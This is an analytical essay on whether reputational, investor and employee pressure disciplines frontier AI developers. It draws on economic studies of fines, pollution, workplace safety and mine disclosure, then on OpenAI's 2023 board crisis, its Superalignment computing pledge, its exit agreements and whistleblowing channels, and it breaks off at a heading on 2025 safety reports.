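# Reputational, investor and employee pressure as informal sanctions on frontier AI developers

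## What informal sanctions are and what they have achieved in other industries

An informal sanction is a penalty that people or firms impose on a company without having legal authority over it. Customers take their business elsewhere, employees quit, job candidates turn down offers, investors sell or ask for better terms, and journalists damage the company's reputation. Legal penalties are the fines, orders, bans and damages that regulators and courts impose. Companies often face both at once, and much of the research on informal sanctions is about separating their effects.

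Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Outsiders learn about the safety of these models mainly from system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and says what the company will do if it finds them. Where no law sets a penalty for publishing a thin system card or breaking a safety framework, the company faces consequences only if the people it depends on impose them. Economists have studied whether such people do so, and whether it changes anything, for longer in other industries.

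### The chain from lapse to changed conduct

For an informal sanction to work, several things must happen in order. A lapse becomes public, and people who can withhold something the company needs notice it and believe the report. They act on it, and the company feels the loss. Finally, the company changes its conduct, or other companies change theirs to avoid the same treatment.

The chain can break at any link. If only a few specialists read a damning document, it breaks at the second. If users are angry but their employer has paid for a year's subscription, it breaks at the third. If an employee resigns and the company finds a replacement within a week, the loss is small. Even a company that suffers a serious loss may respond by hiding its next lapse better rather than preventing it.

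A rough condition for when the prospect of all this would deter a lapse is

d × r × a × L > G

Here d is the chance that the lapse becomes public, r the chance that an audience with leverage then notices and believes it, a the chance that this audience then acts, L the company's loss if it does, and G the company's gain from the lapse. The probabilities are multiplied because each is conditional on the one before.

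The expected loss from informal sanctions shrinks quickly when several uncertain steps must all happen first. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer is considering skipping some testing to release a model early. It estimates a 0.5 chance that this is exposed, a 0.4 chance that anyone who matters then notices, and a 0.3 chance that they then act, in which case the company loses $500m. The combined probability is 0.06, so the expected loss is $30m. If early release brings in $100m, a company that cares only about money would release early.

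At the same probabilities, the loss would have to exceed about $1.7bn to reverse that decision. Certain exposure (d = 1) would raise the expected loss only to $60m, so a rule that forces publication would not be enough by itself. If exposure were certain and the chance of notice also doubled to 0.8, the expected loss would reach $120m and the early release would no longer be profitable. Alternatively, a legal penalty with an expected value of at least $70m could fill the gap.

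The condition is crude. It assumes that managers make this calculation with a fair idea of the inputs. A company that underestimates d will go ahead and suffer for it, and the sanction may then correct its behaviour without having deterred the original decision. Race pressure, the incentive to cut safety effort because a rival may gain from any delay, also raises G. L cannot exceed what the company is worth, so the condition is a poor guard against catastrophic tail risk, a small chance of harm larger than the company could pay for.

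### Share prices and the identity of the victim

Of all the quantities in the condition, researchers have measured L best, because for a listed company the stock market puts a figure on it within days. The usual tool is the event study, which measures how far a share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the market as a whole explains. The researcher first estimates how the share normally moves with the market, from a long run of days before the news. That gives a predicted return for each day around the announcement:

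predicted return = α + β × market return

where α is the share's usual drift and β its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a share has a β of 1.2 and no drift, and it falls 3.2% on a day when the market falls 1%, the market accounts for 1.2 points of the fall and the abnormal return is −2%. Averaged over many companies, unrelated noise tends to cancel and the effect of the news remains.

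The method works badly when news comes out in stages, as it does in the United States, where an investigation, a verdict, a fine and shareholder lawsuits may be years apart. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) avoids this problem by studying Britain, where between 2001 and January 2011 the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange announced a case only after establishing misconduct and setting the payment. Shareholder lawsuits were practically unknown there, so investors did not have to guess at further legal bills. Of 341 enforcement cases, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. The study excluded 28 of these because the news had got out beforehand and 15 because something else complicated the analysis, such as an unspecified amount of compensation, leaving 40.

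Over the three days around the announcement, these companies lost an average of 1.68% of their market value beyond what market movements explained. Fines averaged 0.15% of value and compensation 0.12%. The researchers subtracted both and treated the remaining 1.41% as the reputational loss, the informal part of the punishment, which reflects the expected effect of warier customers and investors. Their main finding is that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. Compared with fines and compensation together, the same averages give a multiple of about five.

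That average combines two very different results. In 26 cases the misconduct had hurt the company's own customers or investors, for instance through mis-sold products or late announcements to shareholders, and the share price fell by 2.62%. The other 14 were cases of third-party harm, which is harm to people who do not buy from, work for or invest in the company, such as trading to move a market price or weak checks on money laundering. In those cases the share price rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fines do not explain the difference, since they were higher on average in the cases of third-party harm. Armour and colleagues favour the explanation that customers who learn that a bank cheats its customers will ask for better terms or leave, but have no particular reason to do either if the bank was careless about someone else's dirty money.

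A sample of only fourteen cases could miss a modest loss. But the gap between the two groups was statistically significant, it persisted when the researchers put most of the discarded cases back in, and earlier American studies had found the same pattern. *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, the three researchers' VoxEU column on their paper, concludes that regulators should set much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, because reputational damage adds nothing to those penalties.

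The split by victim probably carries over to AI companies, at least in direction. Customers can leave if a chatbot leaks their conversations, but a model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers harms people who may never have dealt with the developer. The worst harms that developers' own safety frameworks address are mostly of this second kind. However, the bank's customers got the same service whether or not the bank laundered money, whereas a model that misbehaves towards strangers may also misbehave towards its buyers, so customers can learn something about what they have bought from harm to outsiders.

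It is much less safe to assume that the size of the effect carries over to AI developers. In the British cases a regulator had already proved the misconduct, so d and r were both close to 1 by the time the share price moved. News about an AI developer more often starts with a journalist or a former employee, and the company can dispute it. Of the 40 British cases, 29 also involved financial firms, which depend unusually heavily on trust. A developer without listed shares has no daily share price, so any loss has to show up more slowly, in hiring, contracts and the terms of the next funding round. L may also be small for the very large listed companies, since bigger firms in the British data lost a smaller share of their value, though that result disappeared under some changes of method.

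Pollution gives a second test of third-party harm, with many more cases. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied American companies that had broken environmental law. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, they assembled 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report, and compared these with the fines documented for 148 of the events. The companies lost market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with bigger penalties lost more. Investors therefore seem to have been reacting to the penalties and little else. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that environmental violations "are disciplined largely through legal and regulatory penalties".

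*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on the original period and found the same result. On newer data, it found smaller falls in share price and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

This is the least encouraging result for anyone who hopes that informal sanctions can replace legal ones in AI. If the market reacts to third-party harm mainly because it expects legal penalties, then removing those penalties would remove most of the reaction. Wehrly, writing separately about his research, draws on the economic theory of optimal penalties, which holds that the expected total penalty for an activity, legal and reputational together, should equal its total cost to society. The smaller the reputational penalty, the larger the legal one has to be. This standard is more demanding than the condition above, which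 compares the expected loss only with the company's gain, because a lapse that earns a developer $100m may expose other people to far more than $100m of harm.

An average over 478 violations might still mislead about rare, widely publicized disasters. BP's margins and sales volumes fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and released millions of gallons of oil, according to research cited in the economist Matthew Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*. Some motorists apparently bought their fuel elsewhere even though the spill had not harmed them as customers. So L can be substantial for third-party harm if the event is vivid enough, but this doesn't show that L is substantial before a disaster, when only a skipped test has become public.

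### Workers and mines

Share prices show what a sanction costs a company, but not whether the company then behaves better. The most persuasive evidence on behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release about any facility whose penalties after an inspection exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 of penalties is much like one with $39,000, except that nearby workplaces could read about its penalties in the press. OSHA had not disclosed the rule outside the agency, so companies could not arrange to fall just under the cutoff. Any later difference in behaviour between the workplaces near each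 one is therefore plausibly due to the publicity.

In the 2017 draft of Johnson's paper, a press release about one facility led to 73% fewer violations at other facilities in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents also became rarer at these facilities. By comparison, earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the inspected facility by 28 to 48%. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 40, so the exact number should be treated with caution, but even 40 inspections is a large effect for something as cheap as a press release.

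Johnson's explanation is the most interesting part for AI. Employers probably improved safety where workers could use the news against them, by quitting or by demanding more money or safer conditions. He compared areas with strong and weak unions, using state labour law and local union membership as measures. Facilities in strong-union areas improved substantially, even those without a union of their own, while facilities in weak-union areas did not improve. Press releases might also work by alarming managers about inspectors or reminding them that safety rules exist, but fear of inspectors alone would not obviously explain this difference.

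Staff at frontier AI companies have few unions but often have a lot of bargaining power, because people who can train such models are scarce and rivals want to hire them. That should let staff put strong pressure on their employer when they care about a lapse. There are also few developers, and they watch each other closely, so publicity about one will reach the rest without local news coverage. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association raises the concern that weak unions and struggling local news may make press releases less effective in future. Johnson replied there that workers at companies such as Starbucks and Google now use social media to publicise bad practices themselves.

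Two other differences suggest that this pressure may be weaker on AI developers. The factory workers were protecting themselves, while AI staff who object to a risky release are mostly protecting strangers, and objecting often lowers the value of their own shares. Some will still object, but there is less reason to count on it. The OSHA press releases also reported the violations and penalty from a government inspection, so readers didn't have to wonder whether they were true.

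Mining provides evidence on a separate step, in which people notice information that is already public. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their mine-safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public elsewhere, so if the rule changed conduct, it had to do so by changing who saw them.

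Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners were subject to the disclosure rule with mines whose owners were not. Safety citations and injuries fell at the mines under the rule, and so did labour productivity. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that the working paper covered 151 mine owners and found about 11% fewer citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer injuries. Investors also reacted to the disclosures. In an early draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, disclosing an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when they find an immediate threat to miners, was associated with an average fall of 0.39% in the company's value. Christensen and colleagues thought greater awareness of safety probably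 explained the changes at the mines, based on how share prices and mutual funds behaved.

The drop in productivity deserves as much attention as the drop in injuries. The mine owners gave something up, which suggests that the pressure was real and that G was small enough for a little extra attention to outweigh it. An AI developer that gives up a three-month lead may be giving up much more.

Injuries are also easy to count and to compare across mines. System cards have no common unit, since each developer chooses its own tests and writes up its own results. An investor who reads two system cards therefore learns less about which company is safer than an investor who compares two mines' injury rates.

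*Whose Risks Count?*, a 2026 preprint by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, matches 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with the SEC filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. American rules require a filing to cover risks that a reasonable investor would think important. The study sorted risks into 24 types and checked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type before the incident or in its next filing. For half of the incidents, the company had done neither. The filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but of only 2% of "social system harms" (disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power). Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

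The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of the improvement was in general warnings, and there was almost none for social system harms. Two language models did most of the study's classifying, though they agreed closely with a human coder on samples. The sample excludes companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which accounts for more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Allmendinger and colleagues also observe disclosures rather than costs, so they cannot tell whether an omitted harm cost the company nothing or the company left out a cost it bore.

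Still, as with the British fines, victims who do not do business with the company are overlooked. The mine rule avoided this by listing the exact items that owners had to report, whether or not investors had asked for them. A general duty for AI developers to report what investors care about would not solve the problem.

### Naming AI products in public

In all the evidence so far, a public authority either made the finding or required disclosure. A case from the AI industry comes closer to a purely informal sanction. In early 2018 an academic audit called Gender Shades showed that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The audit carried no penalty, but it named three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, after giving them advance notice of the findings.

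Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The researchers also tested two suppliers that the first audit had not named. The error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.4% for Amazon's product and 22.5% for the product of a smaller company, Kairos.

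The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that naming companies works and that the effect stops with them. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown whether they also improved in the meantime. The three named companies might already have been preparing new versions. But the largest gains came in the group that the audit had singled out, which is hard to explain by routine updates.

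More accurate software is a better product, so the companies could fix the flaw without giving up sales. In terms of the condition, G was close to zero, and even a small expected loss was enough. Naming several rivals at once probably helped, because each had a reason not to be the last with the flaw. One should expect similar results where a frontier developer can satisfy its critics without giving up much, for example by publishing a late report. Pressure to hold back a finished model is less likely to work, because the competition that hurried IBM and Microsoft towards a fix would then favour release.

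### Five questions for the AI cases

The studies of press releases and mines are persuasive because they have comparison groups (workplaces just under the cutoff, or mines outside the rule). Disputes over frontier developers' conduct between 2023 and 2026 have no comparison group, since each happened once, to one or a few companies, while much else was going on. The best substitute is to trace each link in the causal chain and look hard for rival explanations, using five questions.

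1. Who learnt of the lapse? Exposure to the general public counts for little unless it reaches people who can withhold something. Staff, large customers and investors may also learn of the same lapse at different times, or learn different things about it.

2. What did they demand? A demand for a particular document or a particular change leaves a record against which to check the outcome. General outrage is easy to outlast, and it lets a company choose its own remedy.

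3. What did the company do? An apology, a new policy and a delayed release cost very different amounts, and going by the face-analysis audit the cheap ones should come most readily. It also matters whether other companies changed anything, since most of the benefit in Johnson's study came from neighbours who had never appeared in a press release.

4. How long did it take? IBM had a new version out 66 days after the audit, while Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. For a frontier model, half a year can be long enough for a successor to replace it, and a correction that arrives by then protects nobody who used the first one.

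5. What else was pushing the company? Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, after years of criticism, and one could easily tell that as a story about reputation. But as Allmendinger and colleagues note, the shutdown came eight months after a court had approved a $650m privacy settlement.

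## OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024: the reinstated chief executive and the exit agreements

Staff have the most obvious leverage over a frontier developer, because a company that loses enough of them has little left to sell. OpenAI came under pressure from its staff twice within about half a year. In November 2023 nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had just fired. In May 2024 several safety researchers left, and press reports that OpenAI had made former employees' shares conditional on their silence led it to rewrite its exit agreements.

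### Five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the for-profit company that sold its products. According to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), the directors had a duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. The six directors could dismiss the chief executive.

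On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The decision alarmed shareholders, and Altman spent the weekend negotiating his return. When the talks failed, the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join a new AI research team there, as Tech Monitor (2023) reported that Monday.

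The staff answered the same day with an open letter that called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered a job to every OpenAI employee, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. The first version had 505 signatures from about 700 staff. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

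Altman returned as chief executive less than five days after his dismissal. Three of the directors who had fired him lost their seats: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and two outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board.

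The pressure to reinstate the chief executive worked about as well as an informal sanction can. The demand was specific, almost everyone with leverage joined in, and the board gave way within a week. But the board was the one body at OpenAI with a formal duty to put safety first.

### What the directors later said

The directors explained little at the time. Much of what outsiders know about their reasons comes from a trial in spring 2026, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the competitor xAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission.

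Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than on any single event. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior staff, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

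Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) recounts that Sutskever had been thinking about the problem for about a year before the vote. He and like-minded colleagues had compiled about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents for other directors. In the accompanying memos, which Farrow and Marantz reviewed, he alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about internal safety protocols.

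Altman disputes this picture. When Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so", and he told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism came from his tendency to avoid conflict. Musk also had a competitor's motive for having his lawyers bring out this testimony. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims concerned OpenAI's mission, not whether the directors had been right to fire Altman. Toner had made some of the same points in a 2024 podcast, so she at least did not shape her account for the trial.

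The directors' main complaint was that they could not oversee a company whose chief executive they did not believe. That bears on safety, since directors who learn of a product from Twitter cannot weigh its risks before its release. But it also means that the staff were responding to a sudden dismissal with almost no explanation, rather than choosing between a cautious OpenAI and a hasty one.

Altman's side was much busier. Lawyers and some of his executives worked from his house, while outside advisers joined by video and phone. One of them, the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane, urged an aggressive social-media campaign. Lehane has since maintained that the firing was a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that aims to do the most good possible, many of whom worry about AI catastrophe. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and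 Brockman phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, attributes the outcome to the board's failure to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. The board's case failed at the second step between lapse and changed conduct, because the people with leverage never saw the evidence.

### Why nearly everyone signed

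The staff also had money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, according to press reports at the time. If the company had collapsed, the sale probably would not have gone ahead. Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of signing, because employees who signed could expect either to keep their jobs and shares or to do similar work at Microsoft with the same colleagues. Those who refused risked being left at a company that most of their colleagues had quit.

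It isn't possible to say how far money, loyalty and anger at an unexplained decision each motivated the 97% who signed. The signatures are poor evidence of confidence in Altman, because Murati and Sutskever both signed even though she had given Sutskever material for his memos and he had voted for the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever wrote publicly that he would do everything he could to reunite the company. He seems to have decided that the collapse of OpenAI would be worse than the problem he had been trying to solve.

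Investors pushed in the same direction. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that they were still trying to bring Altman back after the weekend talks had failed, and that Microsoft signalled it would not object. McCauley testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI when she joined the board, partly because its structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. Investors had no vote on whether Altman stayed, but Microsoft could pay for another employer that the staff could join, which gave it much the same power as a vote.

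Many of the signatories may have thought they were protecting OpenAI's mission, and some of the most safety-minded employees signed, so the letter does not show that people who work at AI companies dislike caution. But staff and investors together were able to overrule the board, the body responsible for caution, once they thought its decision threatened the company. Their jobs and shares were worth more with Altman back. Anyone who hopes that staff or investors will discipline a developer needs a reason to expect that their interests will favor safety at the time.

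The departing directors also got little of what they had asked for. They had demanded an independent investigation of their allegations, overseen by a new board. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI selected Taylor and Summers after close conversations with Altman, who had texted Nadella a proposal under which Taylor would handle the investigation. The investigation never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's account of their article. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried at the time because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

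### Leike's resignation and the missing computing power

The changes in November also hurt Superalignment, a research team that Sutskever led. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Computing power is a frontier developer's main expense, so this was an unusually costly pledge.

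Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, and that management repeatedly refused its requests for more chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Farrow and Marantz later put the real figure at around 1 to 2%, Tech Brew reports. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. On this last reading, OpenAI was more or less on schedule. Outsiders can't easily prove that a company has broken such a vague pledge, so it gives them little to press the company with.

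Five sources told Kahn that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the November crisis, though another said it had existed from the beginning. Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about computing power.

Sutskever formally left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Jan Leike, who led the team with him, resigned the same week. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike, by contrast, posted on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*), and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly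 25 members to other groups.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. The approach they described put far more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then building than on theoretical work about controlling future ones. Leike's complaint had been about support for the theoretical work. A commentator at Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. A more charitable explanation is that its leaders had come to doubt that anyone could do useful research on systems that did not exist yet. That view is reasonable, but OpenAI had publicly held the opposite one ten months earlier, and it had been turning down the team's requests before it offered any such explanation.

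In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI remained committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety, now counted across the whole company. That is a much easier target than 20% for one team, because testing new products might count towards it. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Campbell testified that at the end of the year the company also dissolved her team, which had studied the risks of human-level AI.

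### Silence in exchange for shares

On the same day as Leike's posts, the news site Vox published an article about the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed (Vox, quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned. For many OpenAI staff, these were probably worth millions of dollars.

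The clause greatly raised the financial cost of criticising OpenAI. Suppose an employee holds $5m of vested equity and her criticism cuts the company's value by 1%. Ordinarily she would lose $50,000, but under the clause she would lose the whole $5m. The threat could deter her even if OpenAI never carried it out, as long as she believed that it might. Futurism reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team who left in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, refused to sign, believing that this meant giving up his shares.

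OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Altman added that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then obtained hundreds of internal documents. Altman had reportedly signed some that contained the clawback provisions, and OpenAI had given some employees only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo.

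On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, except where they were mutual, as NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing a majority of past employees. According to the letter, Kokotajlo had not lost his vested shares, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

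OpenAI gave way on the clauses within a week, but it responded to the complaint about computing power with little more than an explanation. The clauses hurt current and former employees, and every employee who might one day leave had a personal reason to object. A shortage of safety research mostly endangers strangers, and the British fines and the American pollution cases suggest that the people a company deals with do little to punish it for such harm. Anyone could also check whether OpenAI had removed a clause, whereas there was no agreed way to measure whether it had kept the computing pledge.

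OpenAI also had less to lose by dropping the clauses than by giving one research team a fifth of its computing power. In the condition d × r × a × L > G, the company's gain from keeping the clauses was the silence of some former staff, which was already breaking down by the time Vox had the documents. Giving the team that computing power would have meant fewer or later products while rivals carried on.

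OpenAI faced other pressures in the same week. The actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice in ChatGPT, and the company was withdrawing that voice. Legal risk may also have mattered, because an employer that threatens to take back pay its staff have already earned may be sued. But the press reports are the most likely cause of OpenAI's changes, given the timing and how closely the changes matched what Vox had exposed.

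### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees tried to turn this into a general rule with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to TIME. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Until there is effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Laws that protect whistleblowers were not enough, they wrote, because these cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

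1. no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for it through an employee's vested financial interests;
2. a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. a culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

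The last of these principles is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories softened it by agreeing that staff should first use an anonymous process, once one exists. OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle twelve days earlier.

Six of the thirteen signatories, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously, which shows how much fear remained. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name.

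They also made few specific charges. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, outsiders had no particular lapse to react to and could not tell how worried to be, even though the people speaking out probably knew something important.

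The letter asked for procedures and did not address the computing pledge. A company could have accepted all four principles without delaying any model, although it would have faced more exposure afterwards. The principles would raise d in the condition, the chance that a lapse becomes public. As in the earlier numerical example, that may not be enough if nobody with leverage then acts.

### Do resignations punish a company?

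The effect of a departure depends partly on what outsiders learn from it. A person who says they are worried about safety is more believable if they give up a salary and unvested shares over it, because someone insincere would be unlikely to do so. By this standard, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is among the strongest signals in the affair, and it helped make the Vox story convincing.

Most departures are harder to interpret. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival developer, within weeks, so he probably gave up less than someone who left the industry. But a researcher who goes to a rival hurts the old employer more, because the rival gains what the employer loses. The resignations that harm a company most will often be those in which the person leaving gives up least, so they are weaker evidence of a lapse.

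How much departures harm the company also depends on who leaves. In November 2023, those threatening to leave included nearly everyone who built and sold the products. In 2024, those leaving in protest were mostly safety researchers, a small part of the workforce whose job was partly to slow things down. Losing them may have done OpenAI very little harm in the short run, and it freed some computing power. The company's valuation rose roughly tenfold between the planned share sale of 2023 and the $852bn that KTVU reported at the time of the trial. It might have risen further without the departures, but any loss is too small to detect against that growth.

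An employee who resigns also gives up the chance to object to later decisions. For example, a researcher who has a 10% chance of changing each of the next ten safety decisions if she stays can expect to change one of them. A public resignation with a 30% chance of changing one decision would achieve less. If management has stopped listening and her chance per decision is only 1%, she can expect to change 0.1 decisions by staying, so resigning is better. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point", which sounds like the second situation. Even so, the Superalignment team lasted no more than a few days after its two leaders left. When the most worried people leave first, the remaining staff are, on average, less likely to object to the next lapse.

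Those who stay also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's retreat removed the threat of losing everything, but staff still own part of the company they might criticise. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7bn, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him $70m. Equity might make staff more careful about a scandal that would lower the share price, but it gives them no financial reason to care about harm to strangers that the company never has to pay for. Some people will speak up anyway, as Sutskever did in his memos. But a fellow director remembered him as "terrified". He photographed documents with a phone, apparently so that company devices would not record it, and sent the memos as disappearing messages.

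### Internal channels

If resigning gives up an insider's position and speaking publicly is expensive, one response is to make it safer to object internally. A protected channel lets a researcher report a skipped test without resigning or calling a journalist. Most whistleblowers would apparently prefer this. Three-quarters of award recipients under the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally.

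In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, launched a campaign with other whistleblowing groups and academics to make developers publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Of the six companies it looked at, only OpenAI had done so, after the uproar over the exit agreements. The campaigners also asked for regular figures on the number of reports and their outcomes, which no major AI company was publishing. They argue that the policies contain no trade secrets, and that publishing them would let job candidates and staff compare employers and let outsiders point out gaps. Some insiders had told them that they did not know their own company's procedure and felt uncomfortable asking about it.

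Since January 2026, a California statute has protected staff who handle safety risks at frontier developers when they report a serious danger to the public, even if the conduct they report is legal. It also requires the largest developers to give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Since then, companies' own policies have been uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades developers on safety, found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Meta's policy scored reasonably well on quality, but the institute judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This is a good argument for the campaign's demand for figures on outcomes as well as policies.

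The events of November 2023 expose a more basic weakness of a channel that ends at the board, which is that the board may be unable to enforce its own decisions. Sutskever's concerns did reach the directors, who believed him and used their strongest power, removing the chief executive. Within five days the staff and investors had reversed the decision and three of the directors were gone. This is why it matters that the "Right to Warn" signatories also asked for a route to regulators and to an independent organisation, whose members OpenAI's employees could not have forced out by threatening to join Microsoft.

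## Safety reports published late or not at all in 2025

Anyone can check whether a company has released a model without the system card it promised, so this kind of lapse can come to light without help from insiders. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each released a major model without a promised card, and each faced public complaints from people who had almost no leverage over the company.

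### What the companies had promised

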